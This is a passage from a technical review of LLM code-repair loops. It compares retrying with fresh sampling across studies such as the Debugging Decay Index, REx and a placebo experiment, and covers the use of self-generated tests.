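Repair rates depend heavily on the kind of failure. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, they were about 77% for undefined names, about 66% for syntax errors and about 45% for assertion failures. On MBPP, which has shorter tasks, the repair rate for assertion failures was about 63%. The first retry therefore tends to fix the crashes, and wrong answers make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

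Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar ranking on programming practice problems from LeetCode. They counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more test cases than the last, which is far easier than passing them all. Even so, the models fixed only about 34% of wrong answers and 20% of programs that ran too slowly, and these two types made up 95% of all failures. They also fixed 15 of 17 compile errors, all in Java. They fixed 24 of 29 run-time crashes in Python but only 4 of 17 in Java, so the paper's general conclusion that such errors are easy to repair holds only for Python.

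The wording of the retry prompt also matters. Arimbur compared a minimal prompt, which contains the error and asks for a corrected function, with one that first asks for a short explanation of the bug and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning about what the error shows, what caused it and how to fix it. This table gives the gain in percentage points on HumanEval after two retry rounds.

| Model | Minimal | Explain, then fix | Step-by-step reasoning |
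|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Scout | not run | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning did best for every model, and by the widest margin, 5.5 points, for the 70B model. Part of that margin is luck, since the same model gained 7.9 points over two rounds with the same minimal prompt in the main experiment. Using that result instead would cut the advantage to about four points, or seven tasks.

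Arimbur also tried the loop on 50 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Llama 3.1 8B went from 10% to 12%, Qwen3 from 8% to 10%, Scout from 6% to 14% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0% to 16%. The gains for Llama and Qwen3 are one problem each. Flash's gain may be weak evidence about debugging. All of its first programs failed, and Arimbur gives as one reason that the problems require a set format for reading input and printing output. A model can fix that sort of mistake quickly after seeing an error message.

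The main experiment has several limitations. Both benchmarks are easy and widely known, and the models may have seen some of the tasks in training. Arimbur ran the experiment only once, so the differences between the prompt runs are the only measure of chance variation. The grading tests also supplied the feedback, so the shares in the table probably include some wrong programs that happened to pass.

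### Longer loops and harder tasks

Kiecker and colleagues allowed up to ten retries. They ran existing tools for writing code, writing tests and translating code, plus a plain chat-style baseline, with three inexpensive models: Google's Gemma-4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The first three or four retries produced most of the gain in every set-up, and retries after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing.

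Their measure makes the decline look steeper than it is. They report the relative increase in completion rate over the previous step, which shrinks even if the model's chance of success never changes. If a model solves half of the remaining tasks at every attempt, its completion rate goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.8%, and the relative improvements are 50%, 17% and 7%.

One of their comparisons ran OpenCodeInterpreter, a code-writing tool, on MBPP with and without the tests in the first prompt. With the tests included, the first retry raised the completion rate by an average of 4.6%. When the model saw the tests only through failure messages, the first retry raised it by 871%. The second retry added 11.0%, compared with 0.7% when the first prompt included the tests, and the two versions improved at similar rates only in later rounds. Nearly all of the 871% gain must come from information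 that the first prompt left out.

A missing function name is the most likely reason for a large gain in round 1 on MBPP. The benchmark's tests call a function by a specific name, so a correct function with another name fails every test. In *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025) tested their system, PyCapsule, with and without the function's name and arguments added to the prompt. It solved 80.7% of MBPP with them and 17.3% without. When a benchmark's first prompt is incomplete, a large gain in round 1 may come only from the failure message supplying the missing information.

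Failure messages don't always contain the information a model needs to fix its code. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on adding error handling to existing code, with up to four retries. The first retry fixed most of the tasks that any retry fixed. After all four, the chance that at least one of five programs was correct was 84.5%, compared with 96.2% when the prompt also contained additional context. Retrying did not close that gap because the compiler and test output did not contain the missing context.

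On harder repairs, retries keep helping for longer. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a system that repairs software packages that fail to build and tests each repair by rebuilding the package. With GPT-5-mini, it repaired 63 of 219 packages in one attempt (28.8%) and 118 within three (53.9%). A constant 28.8% chance per attempt would have repaired about 64% within three, so the success rate among the remaining packages fell, though more slowly than in Arimbur's data. For bug repair with newer models, including GPT-5, *Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (2026) reports that most fixes come within the first five rounds. It also recommends changing models instead of only adding rounds, starting with a cheap model and giving the remaining bugs to a stronger one.

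The strongest evidence for long loops comes from reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. Zhang and Kothari took the 32 LeetCode problems that their four models had failed most often and allowed up to ten attempts, with every earlier program and message in the prompt. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, kept improving over many attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped improving after one or two. When a program gave a wrong answer, the reasoning models' next program passed more tests 52% to 60% of the time, compared with 24% to 31% for the other two models.

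R1 had solved none of the 32 problems in the original single-attempt run, and it solved 69% of them within ten attempts. Some of that difference comes from how Zhang and Kothari chose the problems. They selected problems that models had failed, and some of those failures were bad luck, so a second run would solve a few of the problems without any feedback. They had no comparison with fresh attempts to measure this effect.

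In their two detailed cases, one loop worked and the other got stuck. On a problem about equalizing the numbers in an array at the lowest cost, o4-mini's first program checked too few candidate values. Each failing test led the model to check more values, and its programs passed 98.3%, then 99.1%, then all of the tests. On a problem about paths in a tree, R1 wrote ten programs that were all too slow, and nine of them passed exactly 99.56% of the tests. The model needed a different algorithm, but the only feedback for a slow program was an instruction to make the algorithm faster, which added little beyond the fact that the program was too slow.

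### Why later retries fix less

Retries solve the easier tasks first, so the tasks still unsolved after each retry are harder on average.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones, on every try. On the first try, it solves 45 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, or 50% of the total. Of the 50 tasks left, 45 are hard. On the second try, it solves about 4.5 easy and 4.5 hard tasks, or 18% of those 50. That leaves 41 tasks, nearly all of them hard, and the model solves 11% of them on the third try. The success rate falls even though the model's chance of solving each task stays the same.

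The size of the drop follows from how much the tasks vary. Let $s_1$ be the average chance of success at the first try and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that chance across tasks. If the chances stay fixed, the success rate among the tasks left for the second try is

$$s_2 = s_1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - s_1}.$$

In the example, $s_1 = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.16$, so $s_2 = 0.18$. If all tasks were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the rate would not change. Otherwise the rate falls on the second try, and it cannot rise on any later one.

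By a rough calculation with the formula, fixed chances would need a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points to produce the drop in Arimbur's HumanEval figures from 34% in round 1 to 14% in round 2. The largest possible standard deviation for an average of 34% is 47 points, so the required spread is wide but possible. Differences between tasks and between the seven models could therefore account for the whole drop, though these figures are not enough to show that they did.

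Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general case of repeated independent attempts without feedback. If a model solves a problem with chance $p$ per attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. They confirmed this for each of 128 mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of small research models. But the average failure rate across all the problems fell far more slowly, roughly in proportion to $k^{-b}$ for a constant $b$. They proved that the average behaves this way when a certain proportion of problems has a chance of success close to zero and, under mild conditions, only then. Once the other problems have been solved, the few that the model almost never solves account for most of the remaining failures.

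If the unsolved share after $k$ attempts is proportional to $k^{-b}$, the next attempt solves roughly $b/k$ of what remains. If the tasks' chances of being solved on each attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first attempt solves exactly 1/2 of the tasks, the second 1/3 of the remainder, the third 1/4 and the fourth 1/5. No prompt includes a failed program, so these shrinking gains can't come from the model getting stuck on its own mistake.

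A retry loop can still get stuck. In Arimbur's set-up, each retry prompt contains only the latest failed program, and the temperature is zero. If the model returns the program that just failed, the next prompt is identical to the last one, so the next answer will also be identical, apart from small variations between runs. Every further round is then wasted. In the breakpoint experiment on BigCodeBench, 28% of the ordinary retries were exact repeats.

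The falling share has two possible explanations. The remaining tasks may simply be hard, in which case rearranging the attempts won't help much. Or the failed program in the prompt may be hindering the next attempt, in which case removing it should help at once.

### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, proposed a formula for the decline. They gave 18 models a first attempt and five retries on HumanEval and fitted the curve

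$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $E(t)$ is the effectiveness of attempt $t$, $E_0$ is the pass rate of the first attempt, and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. A large $\lambda$ means that effectiveness falls quickly. The half-life, the number of attempts after which effectiveness is down to half, is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

Effectiveness has fallen by $\theta$ percent from its initial value after $\ln(100/(100-\theta))/\lambda$ attempts, which Adnan and Kuhn round up to a whole number. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder has a $\lambda$ of 0.46, so it loses half its initial effectiveness after 1.5 attempts and 80% after 3.5, which rounds up to four.

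The index also includes $R^2$, which measures how closely the curve follows the data. Adnan and Kuhn call a fit excellent at 0.9 or above, good from 0.7 up to 0.9, and poor below 0.7. Here are some of their results.

| Model | First attempt (%) | After six attempts (%) | $\lambda$ | Half-life (attempts) | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8 | 82.3 | 1.33 | 0.5 | excellent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 72.6 | 1.11 | 0.6 | excellent |
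| Phi-4 14B | 83.5 | 93.3 | 0.77 | 0.9 | excellent |
| Phi-4-reasoning 14B | 59.1 | 81.1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | excellent |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 76.2 | 94.2 | 0.46 | 1.5 | excellent |
| GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 90.2 | 97.0 | 0.76 | 0.9 | poor |
| Code Llama 7B | 21.3 | 45.1 | 0.25 | 2.8 | poor |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 11.0 | 0.12 | 5.8 | poor |

The fit was excellent for 13 of the 18 models, good for one and poor for the three at the bottom of the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every task within two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve. Adnan and Kuhn conclude in both this paper and the journal version, *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models* (2025), that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

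Whether the curve measures a loss of capability depends on how effectiveness is defined. The pseudocode in the appendix to *The Debugging Decay Index* divides the tasks solved at each attempt by the tasks still unsolved, which gives the share of remaining failures fixed. This definition comes from the PyCapsule paper by Adnan and colleagues. With it, a model with a constant chance of repair produces a flat line with a $\lambda$ of zero. If effectiveness were instead the newly solved tasks as a share of all tasks, a model with a constant 30% chance of repair would score 30%, 21%, 14.7% and so on, and the curve would decay exponentially even though the model's skill never changed.

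A mix of easy and hard tasks still gives a falling curve. Fitting the index's formula to six attempts at the mix of 90% and 10% tasks, with the starting value fixed at the first pass rate, gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.68 and an $R^2$ of about 0.85, a good fit by Adnan and Kuhn's standard. For the tasks with evenly spread chances, $\lambda$ is about 0.30 and $R^2$ about 0.96, an excellent fit. In both cases the imaginary model is equally capable at every attempt, so an excellent exponential fit is no evidence that a real model's skill declines. Adnan and colleagues offered a similar explanation in the PyCapsule paper, where GPT-4's retries achieved almost nothing by the third attempt while a small Qwen model kept gaining through the fifth. They suggested that strong models fix what they can early and leave few solvable problems for later.

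Another difficulty is that $E_0$ measures how well a model writes a program from scratch, while every later value measures how well it fixes a program that failed. Effectiveness has further to fall for a model that writes good first programs, so a model that writes bad ones can have a lower decay rate. Llama 2 7B, for example, has the lowest decay rate of all 18 models but solved only 11% of the tasks.

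This affects one of Adnan and Kuhn's main comparisons. Phi-4-reasoning gained 22 points from its retries, and the ordinary Phi-4 gained 10. They take this difference, along with the reasoning model's lower $\lambda$, as a sign that reasoning models are better at sustained correction. But the reasoning model started 24 points lower, which they attribute partly to its answers being harder to parse. It repaired 54% of its initial failures, compared with 59% for the ordinary model.

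### What a fresh start changes

Adnan and Kuhn's second experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. At the point in the loop where the index predicted a loss of 50% or 80%, they deleted the conversation and gave the model only the original task, keeping the total at six attempts. If the remaining tasks were simply hard, restarting would work no better than another retry. These are the percentages of HumanEval that nine models solved.

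| Model | Retrying throughout | Fresh start at 50% loss | Fresh start at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
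| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

The average gain was 4.0 points for the earlier restart and 3.5 for the later one. Llama 3.1 8B solved 16 more tasks with the earlier restart, which for this model came after a single retry. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer task with the earlier restart but improved with the later one. The restarts did not use extra tokens, since they shorten the prompt. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's total fell from about 108,000 tokens to about 89,000.

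The five models at the top of the table did better on the same benchmark once the failed program was removed from the prompt, so that program caused some of their decline. For the models that already solved more than 93% by retrying, the differences are one to five tasks and could be chance. Adnan and Kuhn do not report repeated runs, and they tested the restart points on the same 164 tasks they had used to calculate them, so those points may work less well on other tasks.

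The experiment also doesn't show how much the timing of the restart matters. Llama 3.1 8B did almost as well with a restart after two retries as after one, and no arm restarted at an arbitrary point or at every attempt. The gains may therefore come from restarting at all, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Restarting at every attempt is fresh sampling, and a comparison with it would show whether the retries between restarts are a better use of the budget than more fresh samples.

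## Retrying compared with starting again

Suppose a model's program has failed and the budget allows one more attempt. The model can repair the program or write a new one from the task description alone. A retry loop always repairs. Repairing is the better choice if a repair is more likely to pass than a new program, but the loop's pass rate only measures how often repairs pass.

### The condition for two attempts

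Let $p$ be the chance that a fresh program solves the task, and $r$ the chance that a repair solves it once a first program has failed. Two fresh programs solve the task with probability $p + (1-p)p$. A program followed by a repair solves it with probability $p + (1-p)r$. Repairing is therefore the better choice exactly when

$$r > p.$$

On a whole benchmark, a repair step has to beat $p$ for the tasks that failed the first time. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, that $p$ was 18%, so a repair step that fixes 25% of the failures beats starting again, even though 25% is only half the model's ordinary pass rate. A repair step that fixes 15% of the failures raises the cumulative pass rate from 50% to 57.5%, but a second fresh program would raise it to 59%.

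Repair prompts are also longer. If a repair uses $\rho$ times as many tokens as a fresh program, repairing solves more tasks per token than starting again only when $r/\rho > p$.

With a larger budget, the model can write many drafts and repair each once, or write a few drafts and repair each many times.

### Drafts and repairs in one budget

Olausson and colleagues represented these choices in 2023 as a repair tree with the task at its root. The model writes $n_p$ drafts, then writes $n_{fr}$ repairs for each failed draft, each with a short explanation of what went wrong. The tree contains up to $n_p + n_p n_{fr}$ programs, and they compared its pass rate with the pass@k of the same number of programs written from scratch. They tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 APPS problems. To save computation, they generated one very large tree per task and drew 1,000 smaller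 trees from it for each setting of $n_p$ and $n_{fr}$.

With GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each reached 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs, which would raise a pass rate of 60% to 63%. Two drafts with ten repairs each reached only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh programs. At the best settings, repair improved on the pass rate of fresh sampling by a relative 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained at most 3% on HumanEval and almost nothing on APPS. At small budgets, repair gained little or did worse than fresh sampling for every model. The pattern was much the same when budgets were counted in tokens instead of programs.

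A second experiment helps explain why extra repairs of the same draft made so little difference. Olausson and colleagues took 40 failed GPT-4 programs and asked 16 people, nearly all graduate students, to explain the faults. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation, and 25 more from each of two explanations of its own. For 59 of GPT-4's 80 explanations, the 25 repairs either all passed or all failed. Switching to GPT-4's second explanation changed the number of passing repairs by more than half of the 25 for only seven of the 40 programs. Later repairs of a draft therefore mostly repeat the result of the first, while repairing a different draft gives a new chance of success.

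Replacing GPT-4's explanations with human ones raised the share of repairs that passed from 33.3% to 52.6% overall, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on the competition problems. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations plainly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. The participants could read the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations while they wrote, and 14 of the 20 tasks were introductory, so the experiment doesn't measure how well unaided people would do on hard problems. It does show that poor diagnosis limited repair for models of that generation.

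The rates at which repairs passed all the tests, in percent, show how strongly $r$ depends on the model and the task.

| Model | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4 | 28.8 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 49.6 |

A high $r$ does not by itself show that repair beats starting again, because $p$ rises and falls with it. Programs for easy tasks are easy to repair, but they are also easy to write afresh. On competition problems, only 1.5% of GPT-3.5's repairs passed, yet its repair trees still beat fresh sampling by up to 34%, presumably because fresh programs passed even more rarely. Its baseline pass rates on introductory APPS problems and HumanEval were very similar, but of the two, repair beat fresh sampling only on HumanEval. Olausson and colleagues suspect that ambiguous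 task descriptions and uninformative tests explain part of such differences, but they did not test this.

### Contest problems with hidden tests

Olausson and colleagues used all the tests in the loop. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 on CodeContests, using only the public tests. Each method could generate three programs and submit one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

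| Model | One program | Three fresh programs | One program, up to two retries | Three fresh, with reasoning prompts | Up to two retries, with reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.0 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 31.8 | 40.1 |

Plain retrying scored 4.5 points lower than fresh sampling with GPT-4o, but 2.2 and 2.5 points higher with the two Llama models. Dividing each gain by the share of problems that a single program left unsolved gives a rough idea of why. Retries solved about 7% of GPT-4o's failures, 8% of the 70B model's and 11% of the 405B model's, while two more fresh programs solved about 13%, 5% and 7%. GPT-4o repaired its programs almost as well as the 70B model did. Retrying did worse than fresh sampling with GPT-4o because starting again worked unusually well for that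 model, which suggests that many of its first failures were bad luck.

With reasoning prompts, which ask the model to think in words before writing code, retrying beat fresh sampling for all three models. For the Llama 3.1 family, the best scheme was to ask for reasoning only after the first attempt failed, which spends the extra tokens only on problems the model didn't solve at first.

Larger budgets didn't change the results much. Zheng and colleagues also ran Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using up to 300 generations per problem and more randomness in the sampling. At an equal number of generations, retries without reasoning prompts usually scored less than two points higher than starting again, and both 8B models did slightly worse with retries at the smallest budget.

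They also found that the more detail the feedback contained, the more the next program resembled the failed one. For most models, a pass or fail verdict or a plain list of failed tests worked best, and debugger-style feedback with the values of variables was no better. Staying close to the failed program is sensible when the problem is easy and the bug is small, but on contest problems the plan itself is often wrong, and many attempts help only if they differ.

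### Letting the test results decide

A fixed tree divides the budget before any tests run. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces an algorithm, REx (Refine, Explore, Exploit), that divides the budget according to the results so far. REx treats each failed program as a slot machine. Playing a machine means asking the model for one repair of that program, and the play wins if the repair solves the task. A failed repair becomes a new machine. The algorithm has to balance playing the machine that looks best against trying others it has hardly played.

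For each program, REx keeps an estimate of $\theta$, the chance that the next repair of it will succeed. The estimate is a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(1 + Ch,\;\; 1 + C(1-h) + N\bigr).$$

Here $h$ is the share of the tests that the program passes, $N$ is the number of failed repairs of it so far, and $C$ is a constant that sets how much weight $h$ gets. The average of the distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of the two,

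$$\frac{1 + Ch}{2 + C + N}.$$

(The paper prints $2 + 2C + N$ in the denominator, which does not follow from its own formula.) Before each call, REx draws one random value of $\theta$ for every program and repairs the program with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. A program with good test results usually has the highest draw, but sometimes a rarely chosen one does.

REx treats starting again as repairing an empty program, which competes with the other programs for repair. The empty program has the distribution $\text{Beta}(1, 1+N)$, where $N$ counts the fresh programs written so far. Tang and colleagues found that $C = 20$ worked well across their hard benchmarks. With that value, suppose the model has written three fresh programs, which pass 0%, 20% and 80% of the tests. Their averages are 0.05, 0.23 and 0.77, and the average for a fresh start has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.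 REx will nearly always repair the program that passes 80%. After 12 failed repairs, that program's average is down to 0.5, and other programs get a larger share of the calls. The averages are useful only for ranking, because they greatly overestimate the chance that a repair will pass. In the experiments of Olausson and colleagues, only about one in nine of GPT-4's repairs on APPS passed.

REx has little information to guide it when a task has a single visible test. Every failed program then has $h = 0$ and starts with an average of 1/22, so REx writes mostly fresh programs at first. REx will also waste many calls on a program that passes nearly all the tests but has the wrong plan, like the coin-paying program that always takes the largest coin.

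With GPT-4 and up to 300 calls per problem, REx needed about half as many calls as the alternatives on APPS competition problems, but no fewer on introductory ones. With the full budget, it solved only modestly more problems. A simpler method, which writes a fixed number of drafts and then repairs them in turn, did nearly as well as REx on the competition problems. On APPS, that method did better with 25 drafts than with 50 or 100. Tang and colleagues present this as a disagreement with Olausson and colleagues' advice to start with many drafts, but the two results are consistent, because the trees in the 2023 study had at most 25 drafts.

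Later work tries to find a better guide than the share of tests passed. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes CodeTriage, which learns to predict whether a proposed edit is worth pursuing from the edit's content. It does not change the model that writes the edits.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) makes a bolder argument, that an ordinary retry loop approximates Thompson sampling without any added algorithm. Training data contains many histories of failed attempts followed by a working solution, so a model that continues such a history should pick each next program with roughly the probability that it is the right one. The evidence is indirect, mainly that programs stay varied over the rounds while gradually settling down. The argument fits badly with the exact repeats among the ordinary retries in the breakpoint experiment, because a method that chose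 programs by their probability of being right would never choose one that a test had already ruled out.

### A placebo test on small models

A retry prompt adds the failed program, evidence from the tests, an instruction to try again, and a good deal of length all at once. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separates their effects, much as a drug trial separates the effect of a drug from the effect of taking a pill.

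The experiment used three small models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to HumanEval and MBPP. İşcan kept only cases in which a model had written eight programs for a task and none had passed the public tests. That left 290 pairs of a task and a model, covering 202 tasks. For each pair, the model then wrote four new programs under each of five conditions. A pair counted as solved under a condition only if at least one of the four programs passed both the public tests and the extra ones, which no prompt contained.

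When a prompt included a failed program, it was always the best one so far. The test facts were up to six failed public tests, each with its input and expected output. The placebo replaced them with the same number of general statements about requirements that contained nothing about the task. İşcan later added a sixth condition, which included the instruction to write a corrected, different solution but did not include a program.

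| What the prompt contains besides the task | Pairs solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Failed program and instruction | 8 |
| Nothing (fresh sampling) | 26 |
| Test facts only | 15 |
| Failed program, instruction and test facts | 26 |
| Failed program, instruction and placebo text | 11 |
| Instruction only | 23 |

Giving the model the failed program without test facts made results worse. Fresh sampling solved 25 pairs that this condition missed and missed 7 that it solved, a difference of 18. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The instruction cannot be the main cause, since the model solved 23 when given the instruction without the program. Adding the test facts to the program recovered the whole loss, while placebo text of nearly the same length recovered only 3 of the 18 pairs, so the content of the facts mattered, not just the added text.

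Yet the full retry prompt only matched a prompt that contained just the task. The result is more striking because İşcan chose tasks that fresh sampling had failed to solve eight times, which should favour any other method.

On the public tests alone, fresh sampling would have solved 42 pairs and the full retry prompt 35. That lead disappeared because more of the fresh-sampling programs failed the extra tests.

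İşcan suggests that a wrong program in the prompt anchors the model, making it more likely to repeat the same mistake. That is plausible, but prompts averaged about 1,290 characters with the failed program and about 410 without it, so small models may just handle longer prompts badly. İşcan did not run a control with irrelevant code of the same length, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

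The tie at 26 solved pairs is also uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.4 percentage points in favour of fresh sampling to 4.4 in favour of retrying, or about 13 pairs either way, half of what each method solved. The two methods solved only six of the same pairs, but this is not evidence that they suit different tasks, because two runs of fresh sampling would also overlap very little when success is this rare.

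İşcan first noticed the main effects on these 290 pairs and then confirmed them on the same pairs with new generations, so the confirmation is little evidence about other tasks. On 60 further pairs, the differences shrank to a single pair, and the placebo beat the test facts by three pairs to one. That sample was too small to settle anything, but it casts some doubt on the facts' advantage over the placebo. All of these results come from very small models on short Python exercises, with one wording of each prompt.

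One result links this experiment with REx. İşcan sorted the pairs by how many public tests the best failed program had passed. Where it had passed none, fresh sampling solved eight more pairs than the full retry prompt. Where it had passed at least a third, the retry prompt solved ten more. Because this pattern was found after the fact, İşcan ran a new experiment on 69 pairs from the group that had passed at least a third. The retry prompt again beat fresh sampling, but only by six pairs, which could be chance, and it beat the placebo by just one. A richer prompt that included the values the program had returned did no better. Programs that already pass a good share of the tests may therefore be the right ones to repair, but for models of this size the gain is small and uncertain.

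### Why the answer depends on the model

In Arimbur's 2026 comparison on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B solved more tasks by repair (93.3%) than by resampling (90.9%), while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved more by resampling (79.9%) than by repair (76.8%). The gaps are four and five tasks, respectively. Besides the feedback, the methods differed in temperature, which was zero for repairs and 0.8 for fresh samples, and only the repair prompts could contain lines from the grading tests.

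Arimbur also reports that, with the 70B model, repair used 112,000 tokens and fresh sampling used 231,000. But the fresh-sampling run wrote all five programs for every task, even when the first one passed. If it had stopped at the first success, as the repair loop did, it would have needed roughly 75,000 tokens, so the reported difference comes from counting the extra programs.

The breakpoint experiment had better controls and supports the same conclusion. As the models grew, fresh sampling fixed fewer of the leftover failures, while repair with a trace fixed about as many. The largest model in either comparison had 72 billion parameters, so both results are only weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

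There is good reason to expect this pattern. If a model either always solves a given task or never does, then every task it fails has $p = 0$, so a new draft cannot succeed and any successful repair is an improvement. A stronger model comes closer to this extreme on ordinary tasks. It makes few careless mistakes, and when it fails, it tends to misread the task in the same way each time. A failed test can correct that misreading, but more drafts will not. A weak model fails partly by chance, so its next draft has a fair chance of succeeding.

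Stronger models also have a higher $r$ because they make better use of the evidence. On HumanEval, GPT-4's repairs passed more than five times as often as Code Llama's. In İşcan's experiment, seeing the failed program made the small models do worse, and the test facts only made up for that loss.

However, whether a model counts as strong depends on the task. GPT-4o was a capable model in 2024, but on contest problems it did better by starting again than by plain retrying. When the plan is wrong, the failed program is a poor starting point for a model of any size.

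For a capable model with visible tests, the evidence supports one or two repairs of a failed program, followed by a fresh start from the task description. The gains from fresh starts in the Debugging Decay Index experiment fit this rule. The repair prompt should contain a failed input and its expected output, because showing the model a failed program without them can be worse than showing it nothing. When many attempts are possible, it is better to write many drafts and repair each promising one once. A program that passes no tests is seldom worth repairing. With a very small model, or when the only feedback is that a hidden test failed, writing new programs is safer than repairing failed ones.

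Anyone running a test-and-repair loop can also measure directly how often a repair succeeds and how often a fresh program does. After one run to collect the failed tasks, the model generates one repair and one fresh program for each, at the same temperature and with the same visible tests in both prompts. The method that solves more of these tasks per token should be used for the next attempt.

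## Where the tests come from, and what they miss

The comparisons between repairing and starting again used tests from a benchmark, and most of those tests were correct. A programmer who asks a model for a new function seldom has tests ready, so someone has to write them before the loop can start.

A script can easily produce thousands of test inputs. Expected outputs are harder to produce because they require knowing what the program should do. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend recording, for any test, who proposed the input, who decided the expected output, and what confirmed that decision. The phrase "generated test" doesn't specify any of these.

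### Benchmark, user or model

Ground-truth tests get their expected outputs from the people who wrote the task or from a reference solution. They exist only because someone has already solved the problem. Experiments that give a model the results of these tests, such as those by Arimbur and by Olausson and colleagues, show how well it uses good feedback, but most users cannot provide feedback that good.

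Users know what they want the program to do, so a single example from them can settle an ambiguity. In the odd-numbers exercise, a system could ask whether the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12 or 1, and the answer would rule out the wrong reading of "even positions" before the model wrote any code. Liang and colleagues describe research on systems that propose examples for the user to accept, reject or correct. They warn that some experiments replace the user with a reference solution, which answers questions that a real user might find ambiguous or tedious.

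Writing tests also takes time. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft in which writing tests before code reduced defect density by up to 90% and lengthened development by up to 35%.

A model that writes its own tests works from the same task text it used to write the program, so a misreading can end up in both. Suppose the task is to add the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from 0. If the model counts from 1 instead, its program returns 1 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1, where the correct answer is 12, and its test will probably expect 1 too. The test passes, and the loop stops with a wrong program. If the program is right and the test is wrong, the test fails, and the loop prompts the model to change a program that works.

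### Debugging against self-written tests

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured how often this happens and how much harm it does. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on HumanEval, 378 MBPP tasks and 450 LiveCodeBench problems. For each problem, the model wrote one program and ten tests based on the task description. A script ran the program on those tests, and the model could revise the program up to twice.

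They compared a bare verdict, the failure details (the test's input, the expected output and the program's output) and a trace. The trace gave the input and the variables recorded block by block, as in LDB, but neither the expected output nor the verdict, so the model had to judge whether the run looked right. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval tasks solved after two retry rounds, graded with the larger HumanEval+ test suite. One column shows the same loop with the benchmark's own tests for comparison.

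| Model | No retry | Benchmark's tests, failure details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, failure details | Own tests, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

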